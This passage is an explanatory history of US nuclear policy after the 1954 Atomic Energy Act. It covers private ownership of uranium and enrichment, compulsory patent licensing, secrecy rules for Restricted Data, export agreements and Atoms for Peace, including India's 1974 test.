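Congress treated source material differently, letting companies and individuals own uranium ore, the mines it came from and the mills that processed it. As before 1954, they needed a license to transfer mined uranium. Congress also told the AEC not to require reports that would discourage independent prospecting. The government had reserved the uranium under some public land it had transferred to private owners, and section 68 let the owners apply to have the reservation removed. People who had learned of deposits from confidential official information could not profit by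 claiming the land.

This was a reasonable place to draw the line, because nobody can make a bomb directly from natural uranium, and because finding ore required many people to take small risks in remote places, which government agencies do badly. By June 1957 twelve uranium mills were operating, eleven of them private, and companies were building or planning ten more. Output of uranium concentrate rose from 1,600 tons in the second half of 1955 to 4,200 tons in the first half of 1957.

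But uranium mining was a private industry, and the AEC bought nearly everything it produced. The AEC guaranteed ore prices and had paid 1,066 operators more than $10.5 million in bonuses for the first ore from new mines. Miners could own uranium and sell it to the AEC, but once the AEC had enriched it, utilities could only lease it. By 1957 the AEC believed it had enough uranium in sight for ten years, so the miners would eventually need other buyers.

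### The change to private ownership

The ownership of fuel and of enrichment moved to companies in steps over more than half a century:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 30, 1954 | Companies may own reactors and lease fuel |
| August 26, 1964 | Companies may own fissile material under license |
| January 1, 1969 | Reactor owners may pay the AEC to enrich their own uranium |
| January 1, 1971 | The AEC may no longer lease new fuel to power companies; guaranteed plutonium purchases end |
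| June 30, 1973 | The last power-reactor fuel leases end |
| July 1, 1993 | A government corporation takes over enrichment |
| July 28, 1998 | The government sells the corporation to private investors |
| June 2010 | The first privately owned commercial enrichment plant opens |

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on August 26, 1964. The act repealed section 52 of the 1954 law, which had given the government title to all special nuclear material in the United States. It also deleted Congress's 1954 finding that this title was essential to defense.

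Military demand was falling by then. In 1964 the United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons, which left its enrichment plants with spare capacity. Supporters of the bill argued that the government should not finance a growing commercial industry's fuel, since the value of leased uranium could eventually reach billions of dollars. Uranium miners wanted private customers because the AEC planned to stop buying ore at the end of 1970. The coal industry saw cheap fuel leases as a subsidy to its competitor.

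Utilities had less reason to hurry. Ownership would free them from the AEC's lease terms, but they would have to raise the money for the fuel themselves, usually at a higher rate than the AEC charged. Congress addressed this concern with a long transition, letting power companies choose between leasing and buying until the end of 1970. The AEC could also promise to buy back unused fuel, which reduced the buyer's risk. After June 1973 power companies could no longer lease and had to own their fuel, which the law had still forbidden in 1963. Universities and other users of research reactors could still lease material or receive it as a grant.

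In the same law, Congress ended the military price for civilian plutonium. Guaranteed payments could no longer exceed the AEC's estimate of what plutonium was worth as fuel, and they covered only deliveries before 1971. If the AEC's estimate had stayed at $12, this change would have more than tripled the owner's net fuel charge in the example above.

The main objection to private ownership, which Truman had raised in 1946, was that material in private hands might end up in a weapon. Congress answered it by separating ownership from control. The revised Act directed the AEC to control fissile material "whether owned by the Government or others". Nobody could own, possess, move, import or export it without a license. The AEC could refuse a license on security or safety grounds, and it gained a general power to requisition privately owned material with compensation.

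A case that emerged in 1965 suggests that federal title had never been much protection. The AEC found that the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a fuel manufacturer in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The losses had built up over several years, mostly while the government still owned all such material. Title helped the AEC make the company pay for the uranium but did not help anyone find it. Inspection and accurate measurement would have been more useful, and the AEC strengthened both afterwards.

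### Enrichment as a service

Private ownership would have meant little if utilities could buy enriched uranium only from the AEC's own stock. The 1964 law therefore allowed toll enrichment from 1969. A utility bought natural uranium from a mining company, delivered it to a government plant, paid a fee, and received enriched uranium in return. This finally gave mining companies a commercial market, while the government kept control of enrichment, the step that mattered most for weapons.

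The fee depended on separative work, a measure of the effort needed to divide uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 percent uranium 235, a plant needs about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.3 units of separative work, if the waste contains 0.2 percent uranium 235. At the early price of $26 a unit, the fee for that kilogram was about $112.

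Congress also protected the miners from foreign competition. It barred the AEC from enriching foreign uranium for American reactors to the extent necessary to maintain a "viable domestic uranium industry". The government later relaxed the ban, and when the industry collapsed in the 1980s, mining companies sued to restore the ban. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to impose restrictions that would fail to make the industry viable.

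The price of enrichment was harder to settle, because no market existed to set it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced a policy of running enrichment more like a business. To follow it, the AEC planned to raise the fee from $26 to $28.70, an estimate of what a commercial company would charge if it built and ran a hypothetical plant. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the plan in 1970. That December Congress instead told the AEC to recover the government's costs over a reasonable period. The AEC then proposed an even higher fee of $32, which GAO examined at the Joint Committee's request.

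In the mid-1970s officials proposed a return to commercial pricing, partly because they wanted companies to build the next enrichment plants. No company could compete with a government that charged only its costs, with no profit or taxes. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited the AEC's plants, calculated a commercial charge of $76 a unit. GAO found its assumptions reasonable but noted that other reasonable assumptions would give a higher or lower figure. In another review, GAO favored commercial pricing, partly because it would end a subsidy to the nuclear industry. Congress did not enact the proposal, and the cost-recovery rule of 1970 stayed in the Act.

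Besides a higher government price, the companies that offered to build enrichment plants wanted federal guarantees against failure. President Gerald Ford asked Congress to provide them in 1975, but the bill died in the Senate the following year. Meanwhile, the government was losing control of the foreign market. In 1974 the AEC had stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, which gave other countries a strong reason to build their own. European and Soviet suppliers soon began taking American customers.

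### Selling the enrichment company

In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company, to run the two remaining plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Congress authorized its sale in the *U.S. Enrichment Corp. Privatization Act* of 1996. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the company counted as private only once investors held 100 percent of it, so the government could not keep a minority stake. In July 1998 the government sold all the shares to the public and received about $1.9 billion, including money the company had borrowed.

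The investors bought a business that did not own its plants. USEC leased both from the Department of Energy, which kept responsibility for pollution from earlier decades. The plants still used gaseous diffusion, the wartime method. European companies had moved to centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and need only a small fraction of the electricity. Congress had amended section 41 (*42 USC 2061*) so that USEC could own production facilities, but the company first had to find the money to build one.

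USEC was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, diluted to reactor strength, under an agreement of February 1993. The United States wanted to get as much of this uranium out of Russia as possible, but a private company could make more money by buying less when the price was unfavorable, or by protecting sales from its own plants. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the privatization for this reason. The Russian purchases continued to their planned end in 2013, although disputes over price interrupted them.

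USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013. It spent years developing a centrifuge plant in Ohio but never obtained the $2 billion federal loan guarantee it needed to finish the project. Demand for fuel fell after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and in March 2014 the company filed for bankruptcy. It left bankruptcy that September as Centrus Energy.

Privatization was only part of the cause, since a government agency would have had the same aging plants and European competitors. But an agency could have borrowed more cheaply to build a replacement and would not have needed each stage to look profitable to investors. The government sold the company before anyone had built the centrifuge plant its future depended on.

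In 2026 the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States is at Eunice, New Mexico. It belongs to Urenco, which is owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities. Section 103's ban on foreign ownership did not stop the project because in 1990 Congress had moved enrichment plants from the reactor licensing chapters to the rules for possessing nuclear material. Centrus runs a small group of centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, under a Department of Energy contract, making more highly enriched fuel for new types of reactor.

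American utilities still import much of their enriched uranium. Congress banned imports from Russia in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. In January 2026, more than sixty years after Congress let companies own fissile material, the government was again paying to expand enrichment in the United States. That month the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to General Matter, an American start-up, and to subsidiaries of Centrus and the French company Orano.

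### What Congress never opened

Weapons stayed with the government throughout. Section 91 still required the AEC to get the President's consent each year to make them. The President could order the AEC to deliver weapons or fissile material to the Defense Department. He could also let the department make weapons itself, but not produce fissile material, except as a by-product of running its own reactors.

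Section 92 made it unlawful for anyone to make, own, transfer, import or export an atomic weapon without authority under section 91. Companies could not apply for a license to do any of this. They took part only as contractors, as they had since the Manhattan Project, and they still run the weapons plants for the Department of Energy on those terms. The Act's definition of a weapon excluded any separable means of carrying it, so private manufacturers could build bombers and missiles under ordinary defense contracts.

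This part of the monopoly was easier to keep because no business needed a bomb, whereas reactor owners needed fuel and might want to sell plutonium. But it did depend on material from plants that also served civilian customers, which became a problem after Paducah closed. The governments behind Urenco allow its technology to be used only for peaceful purposes, so its New Mexico plant cannot supply the weapons program. Even the civilian reactors that make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, must use uranium free of such restrictions. The government has been meeting these needs from its Cold War stockpile.

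## Patents and compulsory licensing

A company that owned a reactor could still be barred from using patented inventions in it. If another company held the patent on a fuel rod or a control device, the patent holder could refuse permission and ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop using the invention. An American patent then lasted 17 years, and its holder did not have to use the invention. *Compulsory Licensing of Patents* (Corry, 1958), a study for a Senate subcommittee, traces the rule that patent holders need not use their inventions to a 1908 Supreme Court decision. Members of Congress had proposed compulsory licensing many times since then, but Congress had enacted it in only a few cases, including atomic energy.

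General Electric, Westinghouse and a few other contractors knew from their secret government work which problems remained, so they could patent the solutions before outsiders had heard of the problems. Eisenhower had warned that these contractors could gain a monopoly once the government gave up its own. In sections 151 to 160 of the Act, Congress responded with public ownership of some inventions and compulsory licensing of others.

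### Which inventions a company could own

In section 151, the U.S. Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. It dropped the 1946 ban on patenting inventions useful solely for producing fissile material, so a company could now patent a new way of enriching uranium. An invention with both military and civilian uses could be patented, but the patent gave its owner no rights over its use in weapons. The government owed compensation for any existing rights it revoked. Anyone who invented something useful in atomic energy had 90 days to report it to the AEC or apply for a patent, and the Patent Office showed the AEC the applications.

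Under Section 152, an invention made under any contract "or other relationship" with the AEC counted as the AEC's own, even if the agency had paid nothing toward it. Everyone who applied for an atomic patent had to state under oath how the invention came about. The AEC then had 90 days to claim the patent, and the applicant could contest the claim before a Patent Office board and in court. Congress also let the AEC decide when to waive its claim.

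In section 155, Congress barred patents on inventions already known within the atomic program, even if that knowledge was secret. Prior knowledge normally prevented a patent only if it was public, so without this rule a company might have patented something that government laboratories had known for years. The rule protected the public's investment, but it was hard on independent inventors, who could not search secret files before spending their money.

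### How compulsory licensing worked

Under section 153, the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" after offering its owner a hearing. It had to find that the invention was of "primary importance" in atomic energy and that licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's purposes. The AEC could then use the invention itself and license it to others who needed it for authorized work. The 1946 Act had required the AEC to make such declarations, but the 1954 Act let the agency decide whether to make them.

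A company with an AEC license, or an application for one, could also ask for a patent license without waiting for a declaration. The AEC had to grant the request if it found that:

1. the invention was of primary importance in atomic energy;
2. a license was of primary importance to the applicant's work;
3. that work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act; and
4. the applicant could not get a license from the owner on reasonable terms.

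Congress did not define "primary importance", so the AEC had a great deal of room to refuse.

Suppose that in 1958 a small manufacturer with an AEC license to handle enriched uranium wins a $1 million order for fuel rods. The rods need a metal casing that a large reactor company developed with its own money and patented through an application filed in 1955. The large company will license the casing only for a 15 percent royalty, or $150,000, which would wipe out the small manufacturer's profit.

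The firm files an application describing how it would use the casing, how it has tried to get a license, and what would happen to its business with and without one. The AEC must send the application to the patent owner within 30 days, with notice of a hearing, and must hold the hearing within 60 days of the filing. The owner's two good defenses are that other casings would do, which would make this one useful but not of primary importance, and that 15 percent is a reasonable price.

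If the firm passes all four tests, the AEC must license it for the use described. The two companies can agree on a royalty. If they don't, the AEC sets one after hearing from its Patent Compensation Board. The AEC considers how new and useful the invention is and how much federal research contributed to it. At 3 percent, the owner would receive $30,000 on this order. Section 154 would prevent the owner from getting an injunction against the licensed use. If the owner sued, the court could award only the royalty, with interest and legal costs.

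The next manufacturer that wanted the casing would need its own application and hearing. Neither manufacturer would receive the owner's drawings, test results or production methods, because a patent license covers only the right to use the invention. The small firm could therefore win its case and still struggle to make a good fuel rod.

The Senate's 1970 clean air bill took a broader approach to pollution controls and would have required companies to license trade secrets and know-how along with patents. Senator Howard Baker objected that forcing every industry to disclose all its know-how would be unworkable, and the final law covered only patents. *Incentives & Awards*, part of a patent policy study that the Energy Research and Development Administration prepared in about 1976, describes this episode and several others.

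Section 158 of the Atomic Energy Act added a penalty for intentionally using atomic patents to violate the antitrust laws. A court that found a company had done this could order it to license the patent to any AEC licensee that showed a need for it. The penalty was mild, because the owner would still collect a royalty, and slow, because someone first had to win an antitrust case.

### The dispute over patents in 1954

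The Joint Committee's bill included the five years of compulsory licensing that Eisenhower had requested. He hoped that the industry would then be broad enough to do without it. The committee's majority acknowledged that only a few firms might take part in civilian atomic power at first and that they could misuse their patents.

Sterling Cole, the committee's chairman, objected to the compulsory licensing provision in his own committee's bill. He and James Van Zandt, a Pennsylvania Republican, called it unconstitutional, bad for the economy and "socialism run rampant". They also considered it unnecessary because Cole had proposed the provision that became section 152, under which the government would own whatever contractors invented in their work for the AEC. The remaining patents would then reward private effort, and their owners could fairly keep them.

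Chet Holifield and Melvin Price wanted compulsory licensing to have no end date. They argued that it should last at least ten years and that Congress could repeal it once the industry had clearly broadened. They based their case on how hard it was to separate private inventions from public work. A contractor's engineers would still have the knowledge they had gained after a contract ended. They could use it to finish an invention at the company's expense, and the company would then own a patent that depended on years of publicly funded research.

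The House removed compulsory licensing and adopted Cole's provision, which became Section 152. The Senate kept compulsory licensing, doubled its period to ten years, and left out Cole's provision. After the Senate rejected the first conference report, the second conference kept both provisions and returned the period to five years. This was better than either house's proposal because Section 152 did nothing about inventions that contractors made on their own account, and compulsory licensing was a cumbersome way to share inventions that the public had already paid for.

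Cole and Van Zandt told the House that the conferees had promised to take up patents again in the next session. Cole introduced a bill in 1957 to repeal sections 153 and 154, but it never received a hearing.

The five-year limit applied to the application date, so a patent applied for in August 1959 and granted in 1962 remained open to compulsory licensing until it expired in 1979.

### Four extensions

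Congress extended the filing deadline four times, usually in bills that dealt mainly with other matters:

| Law enacted | Covers patents filed before |
|---|---|
| August 30, 1954 | September 1, 1959 |
| June 23, 1959 | September 1, 1964 |
| August 1, 1964 | September 1, 1969 |
| December 24, 1969 | September 1, 1974 |
| August 17, 1974 | September 1, 1979 |

Opinion on compulsory licensing hardly changed over these years. At an AEC meeting in 1958 and in hearings the following year, patent lawyers and industry representatives generally opposed extending it, while public-power and labor groups supported an extension. Loren Olson, testifying for the AEC in 1959, called compulsory licensing a "reserve power". The agency had never used it, and no company had asked it to. Holifield wondered whether the section was impractical or whether nobody had invented anything important enough. Olson thought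 the latter, since the AEC owned so many of the substantial patents.

By 1964 some members of Congress found the policy harder to accept, because companies were starting to build reactors without federal money. General Electric was building one for Jersey Central, a New Jersey utility. Representative Jack Westland asked whether compulsory licensing could apply to an invention from that project. AEC commissioner James Ramey said it could, but only in extremely limited cases. Westland thought a company that paid for its own work should own the results. Holifield replied that the whole technology depended on public spending, so nobody should be able to use it to establish a monopoly.

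Westland's objection grew stronger as private investment increased, but Holifield had a point about the first generation of reactors. Ramey said in the same hearing that only about two of the seven equipment companies were doing really well. As a further reason for an extension, the AEC said in 1969 that it still expected to spend large amounts of public money on the breeder reactor.

The amendment history in the United States Code's *Nonmilitary utilization* lists no extension after 1974. By the next deadline, in 1979, Congress had abolished the Joint Committee, whose members had sponsored the earlier extensions. The section remains law, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for declaring a patent affected with the public interest* still sets out the tests for a declaration, but nearly all the patents the section covers expired long ago.

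### Two applications from instrument makers

The first application for a compulsory license came in 1969 and concerned a medical camera, not a reactor. Picker Corporation made the camera, which produced images from radioactive substances in a patient's body. Hal Anger had developed a camera of this kind around 1957 at the University of California, in a laboratory that the AEC helped to fund. AEC officials first thought the government should own the patent, but after the university objected, they let Anger have it on condition that he try to bring the invention into use.

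Anger initially gave the government the sole right to license others for atomic energy uses. But Nuclear-Chicago, which wanted to make the camera, would accept only an exclusive license. In 1962 the AEC agreed that the earlier terms had been a mistake and kept only the right to use the invention for government purposes. Nuclear-Chicago then got its exclusive license and paid Anger $750 for each camera. When Picker brought out a competing model, Anger and Nuclear-Chicago sued. Nuclear-Chicago offered Picker a license for $7,500 a camera, which was ten times what it paid Anger and about 15 percent of Picker's list price. It rejected Picker's offer of $1,500.

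Most of these details come from Picker's own application, which naturally presents the company favorably. But AEC officials confirmed to the Joint Committee that Anger had made the invention under an AEC contract and that the agency had released it to him. Because the AEC had waived the public's rights, a single company had gained control of an invention that the public had helped pay for, which was the outcome Congress had feared. Compulsory licensing offered Picker a way to get a license despite the waiver.

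Hewlett-Packard applied for a compulsory license in 1975, after losing an infringement suit over a detector that uses radioactive nickel to find traces of pesticides and other chemicals. The patent's owner, Tracor, had licensed five other companies for $40 a detector. According to Hewlett-Packard, Tracor refused to give it the same terms, and the two companies together had about 75 percent of the market. The license would have protected Hewlett-Packard from the injunction it expected.

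Neither application appears to have led to a compulsory license. *Incentives & Awards* concluded that the early concerns about private monopolies and the need for compulsory licensing had not materialized.

The AEC argued repeatedly that the power to compel licensing might help even if it was not used, because a patent owner who knew about it would be less likely to refuse a reasonable request. There is little evidence for this. Roland Anderson, the AEC's patent counsel, said in 1964 that he knew of no refusals but admitted that the agency would not necessarily hear of them. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little reported in 1968 that makers of heavy electrical equipment licensed their patents to one another cheaply. The threat of compulsory licensing may have encouraged this, but companies with many patents often have their own reasons to trade them. The AEC pointed out that Little's report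 did not cover what happened when a company had no patents to license.

There is also little sign that the power discouraged invention, as the National Association of Manufacturers had claimed it would. The AEC's share of atomic patent applications fell from 51 percent in 1955 to 13 percent in 1969, although Anderson said the number it filed had not fallen. Private companies and foreign governments were filing many more.

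### Public ownership in practice

Companies complained more about section 152 than about compulsory licensing. Olson told Congress that a contractor already working in an invention's field could sometimes keep exclusive rights for uses outside atomic energy. The AEC also could not claim every invention. In *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed a ruling that would have given the agency a patent the inventors had applied for.

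Public ownership nevertheless did far more than compulsory licensing to spread the technology. By 1964 the AEC held about 3,300 patents, which any American company could use without paying a royalty. It had issued more than a thousand licenses, most of them to small companies. The agency also learned to attach conditions when it gave up its rights. Anderson said in 1969 that if the AEC were releasing its rights to Anger's invention then, it might require Anger to license other companies. The AEC was already putting such terms into some reactor contracts, where it could settle them before anyone held a monopoly.

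In 1980 Congress moved away from public ownership of inventions across the government by passing the Bayh-Dole Act, which let small businesses and nonprofit organizations keep most of the inventions they made with federal money. The act also removed government-held patents from the licensing rules in section 156, as *Commission patent licenses* in the United States Code shows.

Inventors sought government compensation through the Patent Compensation Board. By about 1976 it had decided 29 of its 38 cases, typically taking more than three years on each. Four of the largest claims involved early discoveries by Enrico Fermi's group, Glenn Seaborg's group, French scientists, and two developers of gaseous diffusion. The government settled all four for less than $1 million in total, although it had spent billions of dollars on reactors and enriched uranium that used such discoveries.

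Representative Craig Hosmer suspected that delay had forced inventors to accept too little. Anderson denied this and said the claims were hard to value, citing an inventor who wanted 6 percent of everything the AEC had spent in one field. Ramey recalled that Fermi suggested "a penny a neutron" when an AEC negotiator asked him what royalty his reactor patent deserved.

Free patents did not make the companies equally competitive. Anderson acknowledged in 1964 that a contractor kept the know-how it had brought to a project and so had an advantage over competitors, even when they could use the resulting invention. Holifield said some manufacturers were finding they could not compete with General Electric and Westinghouse because they lacked the "overall background". To acquire that background, they needed technical information that was often still secret.

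## Secret information for companies and foreign nations

Most of the technical information that newcomers lacked was Restricted Data, the class of secrets that Congress created in 1946 and kept in 1954. In section 11 of the 1954 Act, the U.S. Congress defined it as "all data" concerning:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing special nuclear material; or
3. generating energy from that material.

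The only exception is information that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The third subject covers most power reactor engineering, so Congress was letting companies own reactors whose design was still largely secret.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, whereas Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it. The definition of Restricted Data also does not mention who produced the information. On the AEC's reading, an engineer who worked out a new enrichment method at home, without government help, had created a secret before any official knew about it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

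Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced this idea in a 1980 study printed by the U.S. Congress. He found that the AEC almost never used either phrase but followed the principle throughout its existence. The principle came from the Manhattan Project, where everything was secret, including the project's existence. Senator McMahon's first bill would have let basic scientific results circulate freely and restricted only the techniques for achieving them. His committee found this distinction unworkable and made the whole subject secret by default.

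Congress may not have meant to include a private person's own work. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC that lawmakers probably intended to cover all atomic development, but he suggested amending the law to remove doubt, perhaps by adding "whatever the source". Congress made no such change then or in 1954. The question mattered little in practice while nearly everyone doing such research worked under an AEC contract.

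### Declassification and clearances

In sections 141 to 146, Congress directed the AEC to protect the country's defense and to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that science and industry need, two aims that were hard to reconcile. Section 142 required the agency to review its secrets continuously and declassify whatever it could publish without undue risk.

The Defense Department shared in decisions about data mainly concerning the military use of weapons, and the President settled disagreements. The AEC and the Defense Department could also move such data into the ordinary system of defense secrets. Officials call this material Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because it is still classified. The AEC and the Director of Central Intelligence could do the same with information about other countries' atomic programs.

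Section 143 let military personnel and defense contractors with Defense Department clearances see Restricted Data, provided the department's standards were close to the AEC's. Under section 145, the Civil Service Commission investigated the backgrounds of most other people who needed access. The Federal Bureau of Investigation took over if doubts arose about a person's loyalty, or if the job was especially sensitive. The AEC could match the depth of an investigation to the importance of the data, so it could clear engineers from private companies without investigating each of them as thoroughly as a bomb designer.

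Section 146 denied the AEC any power over information beyond what Congress had granted by law, so the agency could control private research only if a statute authorized it.

### Access permits for companies

The AEC began issuing access permits in 1955, and its formal rules took effect on February 4, 1956. A permit gave a company or self-employed consultant access to Confidential or Secret data on civilian uses of atomic energy. The Department of Energy still has such a program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), an American applicant needs only a potential business use to see most Confidential data but must show a specific need for Secret data. Each employee who will see the data also needs a personal clearance.

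The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported in its *Twentieth Semiannual Report* that companies took up the program quickly. An "L" clearance was enough for Confidential data, but Secret data required the more thorough "Q" clearance.

| Total to date | End of 1955 | June 30, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits in effect | 602 | 912 |
| New L clearances requested | 2,109 | 4,244 |
| New Q clearances requested | 632 | 2,533 |
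| Confidential reports bought | 2,188 | 11,329 |
| Secret reports bought | 437 | 1,984 |
| Classified visits to AEC sites | 838 | 1,351 |

By June 1956 the permit holders included 160 utilities and associated companies, 151 makers of metal products and 128 consultants. They also included 48 insurance organizations, some of which wanted to judge the risk of a reactor accident, and 21 banks and investment companies. A utility executive who could not have seen reactor data in 1950 could now buy reports and visit laboratories. Permit holders had bought an average of about 15 reports each, which was enough to follow the technology but not to match a contractor that had been building reactors for years.

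The permits did not cover weapons, gaseous diffusion or naval propulsion reactors. Excluding naval reactors helped Westinghouse, which had learned to build water-cooled reactors for the Navy. The AEC reduced this advantage by publishing a great deal about the similar civilian plant at Shippingport.

Under the current rule, the government gives up the claim it could make under section 152 to inventions that result from access to its data. In exchange, the company pays for clearances and services, and gives up any compensation if the government later orders it to keep a resulting patent application secret. The government does not guarantee that its information is accurate or that using it will not infringe a patent.

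The best-documented complaints from industry date from the 1960s and are about information going from companies to the AEC. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected to a proposal that would have required companies to reveal a large amount of proprietary information. According to Hewlett, its members said that the AEC had not always kept such information from their competitors.

### Companies with secrets of their own

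The proposal arose from a problem that the permits had not been designed to solve. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium. Companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so barring American companies from the work would have put them at a disadvantage. But a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide, and the AEC did not want the method to spread.

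In April 1961 the AEC required permits for centrifuge work "irrespective of" whether a company wanted government data. Similar wording remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company with such a permit must license its enrichment patents and trade secrets to the government for a reasonable royalty.

By 1964 the AEC's contractors were far ahead of private companies, and the AEC's staff proposed closing the government's centrifuge data to outsiders. The staff also drafted a new regulation for "Private Restricted Data", Part 26, which would require anyone who produced nuclear secrets independently to get the AEC's permission before sharing them.

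Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that Congress had given the AEC this power, because he thought lawmakers would have mentioned such a drastic step explicitly. The AEC's lawyer, Franklin Parks, replied that the 1946 Act had to be read in light of the fear of losing the secret of the bomb. Parks gave a plausible account of what many members of Congress had wanted, but Barrett's argument about the text was stronger.

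When the AEC published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AEC lawyers tried to address this objection by defining the secrets more precisely, but their colleagues complained that precise definitions left too many loopholes. The commissioners put the rule aside in 1969 and never issued it.

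Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the AEC it was studying how to set off small fusion reactions with lasers, research that might also help weapons designers. The AEC went back to signing unpaid contracts that bound companies to secrecy. These contracts avoided the legal question but worked only with companies willing to sign.

### Agreements for cooperation

For other countries, the Act replaced a near-total ban with a system of negotiated exceptions. Section 123 required an agreement for cooperation before the United States could export nuclear material or reactors, or share Restricted Data. The other government had to guarantee that it would:

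- maintain the security safeguards set out in the agreement;
- keep transferred material out of weapons, weapons research and any other military use; and
- not pass material or Restricted Data to unauthorized persons or beyond its jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed.

The President had to find in writing that the agreement would promote American defense and security without unreasonable risk. The agreement then went to the Joint Committee for its 30-day waiting period. The guarantees in the agreement were promises, and section 123 did not require inspections to verify them. Congress left it to the negotiators to obtain inspections.

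Section 144 allowed the AEC to share secret data with other nations on reactors, producing fissile material and safety, but not on how to design or make weapons. The Defense Department could tell allies about the size, weight and effects of American bombs to help them plan and train. In 1958 Congress also allowed the United States to exchange weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain.

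Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955. These agreements typically let the partner country lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium 235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent. This was enough for a small research reactor but poorly suited to making a bomb.

Eisenhower first set aside 200 kilograms of uranium 235 for foreign use, then added 20,000 more in February 1956. In the first half of that year the United States negotiated agreements with 11 nations, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. American companies had contracts to design and build seven reactors abroad, and the government promised $350,000 each to research reactor projects in Brazil, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain. It also trained foreign engineers, gave away technical libraries, and committed 129 tons of heavy water to six countries.

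### The Geneva conference

The first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in Geneva on August 8, 1955, under the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha. The next day, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss gave Bhabha eight volumes of technical information, the first of which described six types of American reactor. *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report, described the delegates as startled. They could look into a small working reactor from Oak Ridge and see the blue glow around its core. A history by Idaho National Laboratory includes a photograph of this.

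Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, treats the release of reactor technology at Geneva as foreign policy aimed at winning "hearts and minds" in the Cold War. The scientists who presented the papers spoke of international cooperation, and many no doubt meant it, but their openness also advertised American reactors.

Officials had been releasing atomic information gradually since the end of the war. In 1948 the AEC released most basic physics and biology but kept work on uranium, plutonium and reactors secret. Officials from the United States, Britain and Canada met regularly to agree on what to declassify. At their 1948 conference they reasoned that a competent rival would eventually discover any scientific fact for itself, and that secrecy would then only slow down the country practicing it. This was a good argument for releasing basic physics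 but a weaker one for releasing industrial methods, which a rival might need many years and much money to reproduce.

Declassification accelerated around the time of Geneva. Under new guidelines, an AEC working group had reviewed more than 30,000 reports by the middle of 1956. It found that nearly 11,000 could be made public and more than 8,000 could be moved to a lower level of secrecy. In December 1956 the three governments announced a second round of declassification to release everything essential for designing, building and operating a civilian power reactor.

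This should have made access permits less valuable, yet 1,417 were in effect by June 1958, and 58 percent of them covered Secret data. Companies evidently still wanted some of the information that remained classified, although renewing a permit was also a precaution that cost little.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Early in 1956, twelve nations agreed on a draft charter for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed in his 1953 speech. The agency was established in July 1957. Its most important work turned out to be inspection rather than the distribution of fissile material.

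American officials had considered this problem early on. In an October memo, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), an official told the Secretary of State that control was very much on the drafters' minds. After a technical meeting with the Soviets and others, he believed power reactors could be controlled in the right circumstances. But the IAEA's first inspection rules dated from 1961, six years after the United States began signing research agreements. At first the agency could inspect only the projects it assisted and those that governments placed under its supervision.

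The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, argues that states adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. In her view, Eisenhower wanted his plan to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable and draw attention away from its military uses.

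### India and the record of Atoms for Peace

Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that it taught other countries to make bombs. Its defenders reply that the knowledge would have spread anyway, and that the United States obtained promises, inspections and influence by supplying it. India's program is evidence for both views.

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had a right to thorough inspections. The reactor began operating in 1960. By 1964 India had built a plant at Trombay that separated plutonium from the used fuel using a chemical process the United States had declassified. American laboratories had also trained many Indian scientists.

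On May 18, 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise. The phrase had some basis, since the United States had its own program to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosives. But American officials had warned India in 1970 that they did not accept this use of the heavy water the United States had supplied for the reactor.

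The United States supplied the two General Electric power reactors at Tarapur under a section 123 agreement signed in 1963, which included inspections. These safeguards worked, and there is no good evidence that India used the reactors' fuel in weapons. The bomb material came from the CIRUS reactor, which lacked such safeguards. The United States had sold heavy water for CIRUS without an agreement for cooperation because the 1954 Act did not require one for heavy water.

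American restraint alone would probably not have stopped India, since Canada supplied the reactor and France and Britain were also offering nuclear help, but it could have made the work slower and more expensive. American reactor exports also gave Washington influence elsewhere. Under American pressure, South Korea and Taiwan gave up plans to separate plutonium in the 1970s. Both depended on the United States for reactors, fuel and military protection.

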